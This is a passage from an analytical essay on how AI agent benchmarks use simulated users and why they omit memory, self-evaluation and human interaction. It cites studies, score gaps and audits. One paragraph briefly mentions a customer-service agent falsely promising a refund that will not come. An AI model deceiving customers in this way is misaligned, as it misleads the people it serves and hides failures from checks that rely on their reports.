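| Short messages | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Messages that change approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| Messages that contain a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Failures caused by the user alone | 40.0% | 62.2% |

The last row is based on 45 failed conversations of each kind. People misunderstood instructions or followed them only partly, and a good agent might have prevented some of the resulting failures. A test with more obedient users gives an agent fewer chances to prevent such failures.

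The choice of simulator also affects the score. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured 67.0% success when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A nine-point difference between two agents' published scores could therefore come entirely from their simulated customers.

Simulated users don't always make a test easier. GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs. Chance probably explains part of this gap. If GPT-4o's true success rate on a task is 20%, it still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks were easier than they looked.

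An average can also hide differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results also predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) checks simulated users against their scripts instead of against people. In one example, a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. It also reports that the most common simulator failure barely affects the agent's reward, so a normal score doesn't show that the simulated user behaved properly.

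Better prompts may not be enough to solve these problems. When Zhou and colleagues added a description of how real customers behave to GPT-5-mini's prompt, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people also scored below the best general-purpose models.

### Can a simulated user report satisfaction?

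Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate each conversation, then had language models rate the same ones. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by more than half the scale, and also overestimated how likely people were to use the agent again. Satisfaction ratings from language models are therefore a poor substitute for asking people.

People also disagreed with the database check, rating 71% of the conversations that failed it as successful and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Part of the disagreement may come from the check itself, since some of τ-bench's tasks have known errors and a customer may be happy with a solution that the answer key doesn't include. But customers can't see the database, so someone who believes a false promise of a refund, like the one in Advani's example, may report success when no refund is coming. A test of customer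 service needs both ratings and a database check because they measure different things.

### Do simulators only need to preserve rankings?

Researchers often use benchmarks to choose between agents, and a simulated user doesn't have to be realistic for that. If it raises every agent's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same.

The order can change, however, if agents differ in a skill that simulated users seldom test. Suppose agent A completes 85% of tasks when the customer gives all the details and 50% when some are missing. Agent B, which is better at asking for missing details, completes 80% and 70%. If simulated customers give all the details 90% of the time, A completes more tasks overall, 81.5% to 79%. If real customers give them all only half the time, B completes more, 75% to 67.5%.

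Neither of the two large studies with real people tests whether this happens. Seshadri and colleagues used a single agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated their simulations with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to check the ranking of the simulators.

Collaborative Gym offers some evidence for using simulated users. Among completed sessions, the GPT-4o agent that could plan when to communicate outperformed the one working alone, whether its partner was simulated or real. The agents' error types also ranked similarly by frequency with simulated and real users, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

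But the simulated result depends on how unfinished work is counted. The collaborative agent delivered 73.5% of its travel plans, and those plans had an average quality of 0.667. The agent working alone delivered 87.3%, with an average quality of 0.591 for the delivered plans. If a missing plan counts as zero, the collaborative agent scores 0.49 and the solo agent 0.52. The ranking also reverses for data analysis. With real people, every collaborative session produced a result because the participants made sure of it, and most preferred that result to the solo agent's.

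Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. This check could reveal a large reversal in the ranking, but it is less useful for agents with similar success rates. To distinguish two agents with success rates of around 65% that differ by five points, researchers would need about 2 × 1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.05² ≈ 700 independent conversations per agent. At nine or ten minutes each, that is more than 100 hours of participants' time per agent.

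## Why benchmark designers left these abilities out

There are five plausible reasons why the six benchmarks hardly test long-term memory, self-evaluation or interaction with a person. The designers stated some of these reasons, and the rest are inferences from how the benchmarks work.

| Possible reason | Documented or inferred? | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Scores must be repeatable | Documented for WebShop and Mind2Web | No live person |
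| Automatic scoring needs a fixed goal | Documented for WebShop | No vague requests, so no need for questions |
| People are expensive and vary | Cost documented for WebShop and ALFWorld; variation inferred | No live person |
| Independent tasks are easy to run in parallel and to average | Inferred | No long-term memory |
| Designers borrowed formats from reading comprehension and reinforcement learning | Borrowing documented; its effect inferred | All three omissions |

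### The cost of people

Yao and colleagues wanted WebShop to give agents feedback automatically, "without the constant need for expensive feedback from humans". They contrasted it with WebGPT, an earlier system that learned to answer questions by searching the web and depended on people to evaluate it.

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld for a similar reason. A robot can practise movements indefinitely in a physics simulator, but the researchers knew of no equivalent for language, "short of hiring a human around the clock", so they created text games to provide one.

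Both statements are mainly about training. ALFWorld's agent BUTLER learned from 100,000 expert games per type of chore. If a person spent one minute on each game, describing the games for one type would take almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. Testing takes far less time. At ten minutes per game, someone could accompany an agent through all 134 test games in about 22 hours. That is a lot to repeat for every new agent, but a research team could do it occasionally. The designers paid people for work they needed only once, including more than 1,600 demonstrations of WebShop tasks.

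Shridhar and colleagues were also writing about a person who describes the world to the agent, rather than a user who wants a chore done. Their ALFWorld statement is good evidence that human language was too expensive for training, but weaker evidence about why an ALFWorld agent can't ask what the user wants.

The Mind2Web paper acknowledges the omission most directly. In the limitations section, Deng and colleagues write that "the user provides a single description of the task goal up front". They add that a real user may want to change the task midway, and that an agent may need to confirm what the user meant. They suggest a conversational version as future work but don't explain why they left conversation out. They had already used ChatGPT to write sample tasks, so they could at least have tried using it to play the user. The saved pages were probably a bigger obstacle, because if a user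 switched from Lisbon to Porto halfway through a booking, the agent would need pages that nobody had recorded.

### Repeatable scores and fixed goals

If two agents face different conditions, a difference in their scores may have nothing to do with their abilities. Yao and colleagues therefore chose a search engine that always returns the same results for the same query, and Deng and colleagues saved enough of each website to replay every task offline. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

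Repeatability is a reason to leave out live people, but it doesn't explain why benchmarks leave out memory and self-evaluation. Researchers can repeat a fixed series of shopping sessions as easily as a single session. They can also ask an agent how confident it is after any task and have a program compare the answer with the result. In 2020 Trivedi and colleagues added a judgement of this kind to HotpotQA. Systems had to indicate whether the paragraphs they had were enough to answer the question, and their judgements were scored automatically.

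An automatic score also needs something to compare the result with. WebShop uses a list of requirements, and Mind2Web uses a recording. Deng and colleagues reworded Mind2Web's instructions to fit the recordings, which removed the kind of gap that might have led an agent to ask a question.

However, the scoring program can have a complete goal even when the agent's instruction is incomplete. *AM-Bench* (2026) starts with fully specified tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting permissions for a folder, and makes six variants of each by changing the information in the request, the guidance or the tools. All seven versions have the same intended outcome, so the same check works for each. The need for a fixed goal so explains why WebShop has no requests like "a good gift for my father", where nobody knows the right answer in advance, but not why the designers never hid a known colour or size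 from the agent and let it ask.

### Separate episodes

The most likely reason these benchmarks don't test long-term memory is that separate tasks are more convenient, although this is an inference. Researchers can run hundreds of them at once, and a failure in one doesn't affect the others.

Separate tasks also give a more precise average. Suppose a test has *n* shopping sessions in series of *m*, and the results of any two sessions in the same series have a correlation of ρ. The sessions then carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

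n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 700 sessions are grouped in series of seven and results within a series have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 700 / 4 = 175. The standard error is twice as large as it would be for 700 separate tasks, although the test costs about as much to run.

Convention probably also played a part. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers related to long agent tasks, calls the episode "the unit of account inherited from reinforcement learning". Yao and colleagues, for example, define WebShop as a partially observable Markov decision process and package it for OpenAI Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments. The reset before each episode clears earlier events, and the reward depends on what the agent bought, whether or not the agent thought it was the right product. TriviaQA and HotpotQA took their format from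 reading-comprehension tests.

These formats have no obvious place for any of the three abilities, so borrowing them could explain the omissions better than any other reason. But the formats don't rule the abilities out. A question can be an action and the reply an observation, as in the 2023 version of ALFWorld that let agents ask questions. It is hard to tell how much the original designers considered such changes, because researchers seldom explain what they chose not to build.

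### Does guidance on rigorous benchmarks favour closed tasks?

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks, based on their own experience and on faults in existing tests. It has two main principles: an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and should get credit only if it completed the task. Several of the more specific items suit closed tasks best:

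- Clear all leftover data before each new task.
- Freeze the environment when the benchmark is released.
- Include in the answer key every state that a successful agent could reach.

Taken literally, the first item rules out memory across tasks. It is meant to prevent leaks, such as one in KernelBench, a test of writing programs for graphics chips, where agents could read correct answers left in the chip's memory. A memory test can meet this requirement if its designers treat a series of sessions as one task and clear the data between series.

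Freezing the environment is harder when it includes a user. Researchers can fix a simulated user's script and the model that plays it, but the user's wording will still vary. The third item is the most restrictive, because nobody can list every good gift for someone's father. Under the checklist, designers can use language-model judges and measures of quality, but they should provide evidence that a judge is accurate.

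Bercovich (2026) gives stricter advice in *Good Benchmarks*, based on work on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Bercovich tells designers to leave nothing ambiguous, reject tasks that need subjective grading and avoid live services. As a rough test of clarity, two experts working separately from the same instruction should be able to write checking programs that accept the same solutions. Bercovich also wants designers to grade the outcome and ignore the process, so an agent gets no credit for a well-timed question.

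There is a good argument for this strictness when the agent has nobody to ask. Some authors make a task harder by deleting words from the instruction until agents fail. The task then tests whether an agent can guess a missing fact, and it may become easy once someone supplies it. But if a simulated user knows the fact, the same gap can be a fair test of whether the agent asks for it.

Bercovich also acknowledges that very few people write precise requirements before giving an agent a task. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 real coding sessions and found that the first instruction was incomplete in 56 of them. Agents could have anticipated many of the missing requirements from the project, so a realistic test would have to reward them for sensibly inferring requirements as well as for asking about them.

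Audits can also discourage deliberately vague tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The figure is rough because the auditor sometimes raises false alarms. When the researchers checked 11 of its findings on Terminal-Bench 2 by hand, 8 were clearly correct. The audit counts ambiguous instructions as problems, such as "sort the records" when the test accepts only one order. This is a defect if the agent being tested has to guess, but an auditor would need to know when that agent can ask a simulated user instead.

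### Could the designers have included them?

Later tests show that a benchmark can include interaction and still be scored automatically. *AmbiBench* (2026), which tests agents on phones, automatically separates useful questions from needless ones. "Should I click the confirm button?" counts as needless because the agent should handle such steps itself. *EA-Bench* (2026) compares an agent's tool use and its requests for information with a reference for each task. But such tests depend on language models that can play a user or judge a conversation, and the earlier designers had no good model for either job.

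Scoring only the final state also tests restraint poorly. In τ-bench, some customers ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. To distinguish a proper refusal from inaction, a test has to check the conversation too.

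The need for repeatable scores still limits newer tests. The simulated user in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* follows prepared observations to keep the evaluation stable, so it doesn't volunteer its requirements gradually as a real user might. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) calculates four measures of collaboration from activity logs, but it uses a simulated analyst whose behaviour the researchers did not fit to human data. It leaves open whether the measures are useful for real analysts. In *Kolab* (2026), real professionals work with agents on problems they define themselves, and the data include human ratings of individual steps. This is more realistic, but another team could not repeat those sessions exactly.

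A narrow test also makes failures easier to explain. If an agent fails a task that involves remembering, asking and shopping, it is unclear from the score which of these went wrong. MemoryArena has this problem, since agents often failed even when they had the correct results of earlier sessions. WebShop scores are easier to interpret because the agent only has to search and choose.

Researchers can keep this advantage by scoring abilities separately on the same tasks. *RealCLI* (2026) gives command-line agents one score for completing the task and another for collaboration. Across 33 configurations, agents with similar success rates could differ in how they collaborated, so a high success rate was a poor substitute for measuring collaboration.

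The designers also had narrower aims than certifying an assistant for everyday use. TriviaQA is a reading test from 2017, so it would be odd to fault it for not testing whether a system asks before spending someone's money. This defence is weaker for Mind2Web. Deng and colleagues wanted to help develop agents that could carry out tasks on any website, and hoped such agents would help people with disabilities or little experience of computers. Those users would have particular reason to want an agent that checks what they meant.

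### Do agent benchmarks still omit these abilities in 2026?

Researchers have long regarded memory and reflection as parts of an agent. *Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents* (2024) included both in its five-part definition, along with a language model, an objective and actions, but did not include the person the agent serves. It called reflection "rethink", meaning that the agent reflects on its last action and the result.

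Two surveys of evaluation also leave working with a person out of their lists of key capabilities. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) lists tool use, planning, memory and collaboration among several agents. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the list in a survey by Yehudai and colleagues also includes self-reflection. That survey does cover conversational tasks, but as an area of application. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* describes agent benchmarks as having a "clearly specified goal", which would exclude a deliberately vague request.

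Many memory tests now exist, but researchers often keep them separate from tests of action. *Harness the Memory* (2026) lists 52 systems whose developers used a memory benchmark, and none of those developers also reported results on agent tasks. The list leaves out systems tested only on agent tasks, so it overstates the separation somewhat. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) finds that memory benchmarks still mainly test whether a system can store and retrieve fixed information. *Momento* (2026), a multi-session benchmark, notes that many agent benchmarks still use only one session. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that tracks whether a reusable agent skill keeps improving over several rounds of feedback.

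A broader count comes from Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*. They reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025:

| Type of measure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Technical, such as success rate or speed | 83% |
| Human-centred, such as trust or ease of use | 30% |
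| Both technical and human-centred | 15% |
| Any measure of change over time | 5% |

If researchers chose technical and human-centred measures independently, about 25% of the papers would have both (0.83 × 0.30). The actual share is 15%, which suggests that most researchers concentrate on one type or the other. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a preference for measures that are "automatable, replicable, and leaderboard-friendly". This fits the reasons the WebShop and ALFWorld designers gave, but the counts alone can't establish a cause. Some of the paper's figures are also unreliable. It reports technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers but only 83% overall, which is impossible if every paper belongs to one of the two groups.

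*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) rates 15 agent benchmarks from 0 to 2 on six aspects, including whether they test an agent's decisions to act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover from a mistake. τ-bench and ToolSandbox, which both have simulated users, received a 2 for decisions. WebArena and OSWorld received a 1, because agents have to make such decisions but the main score only measures whether they completed the task. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The paper concludes that each benchmark covers one part of an agent's behaviour.

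The original six benchmarks still largely omit memory, self-evaluation and work with people. Researchers have since built tests for all three abilities, although most of these tests cover only one or two.

Developers have been slower to report such tests. Zhu and colleagues collected 78 benchmarks, mostly from the model announcements and technical reports of eight companies between January 2024 and March 2025. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they selected for closer study, only τ-bench has a simulated user, and none requires an agent to remember an earlier session. The 78 include only one of the older six, a version of Mind2Web that Amazon reported. The six therefore matter more in research papers than in the results companies publish about new models.

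The evidence for 2026 is less complete. Wang and colleagues took the benchmarks for their audit from the release reports of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. But they kept only tasks with verifiable answers, so we can't tell from their selection how often developers report tests that rely on human judgement. Independent testers provide some of the missing information. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes scores for both τ²-bench and AA-Omniscience.

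*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes another way to fill the gap. Researchers usually replace a benchmark with a harder one once agents reach high accuracy on it. The paper uses CORE-Bench to argue that they should instead keep the old one and use it to measure other things, including how reliable an agent is and how much it helps a person who works with it.
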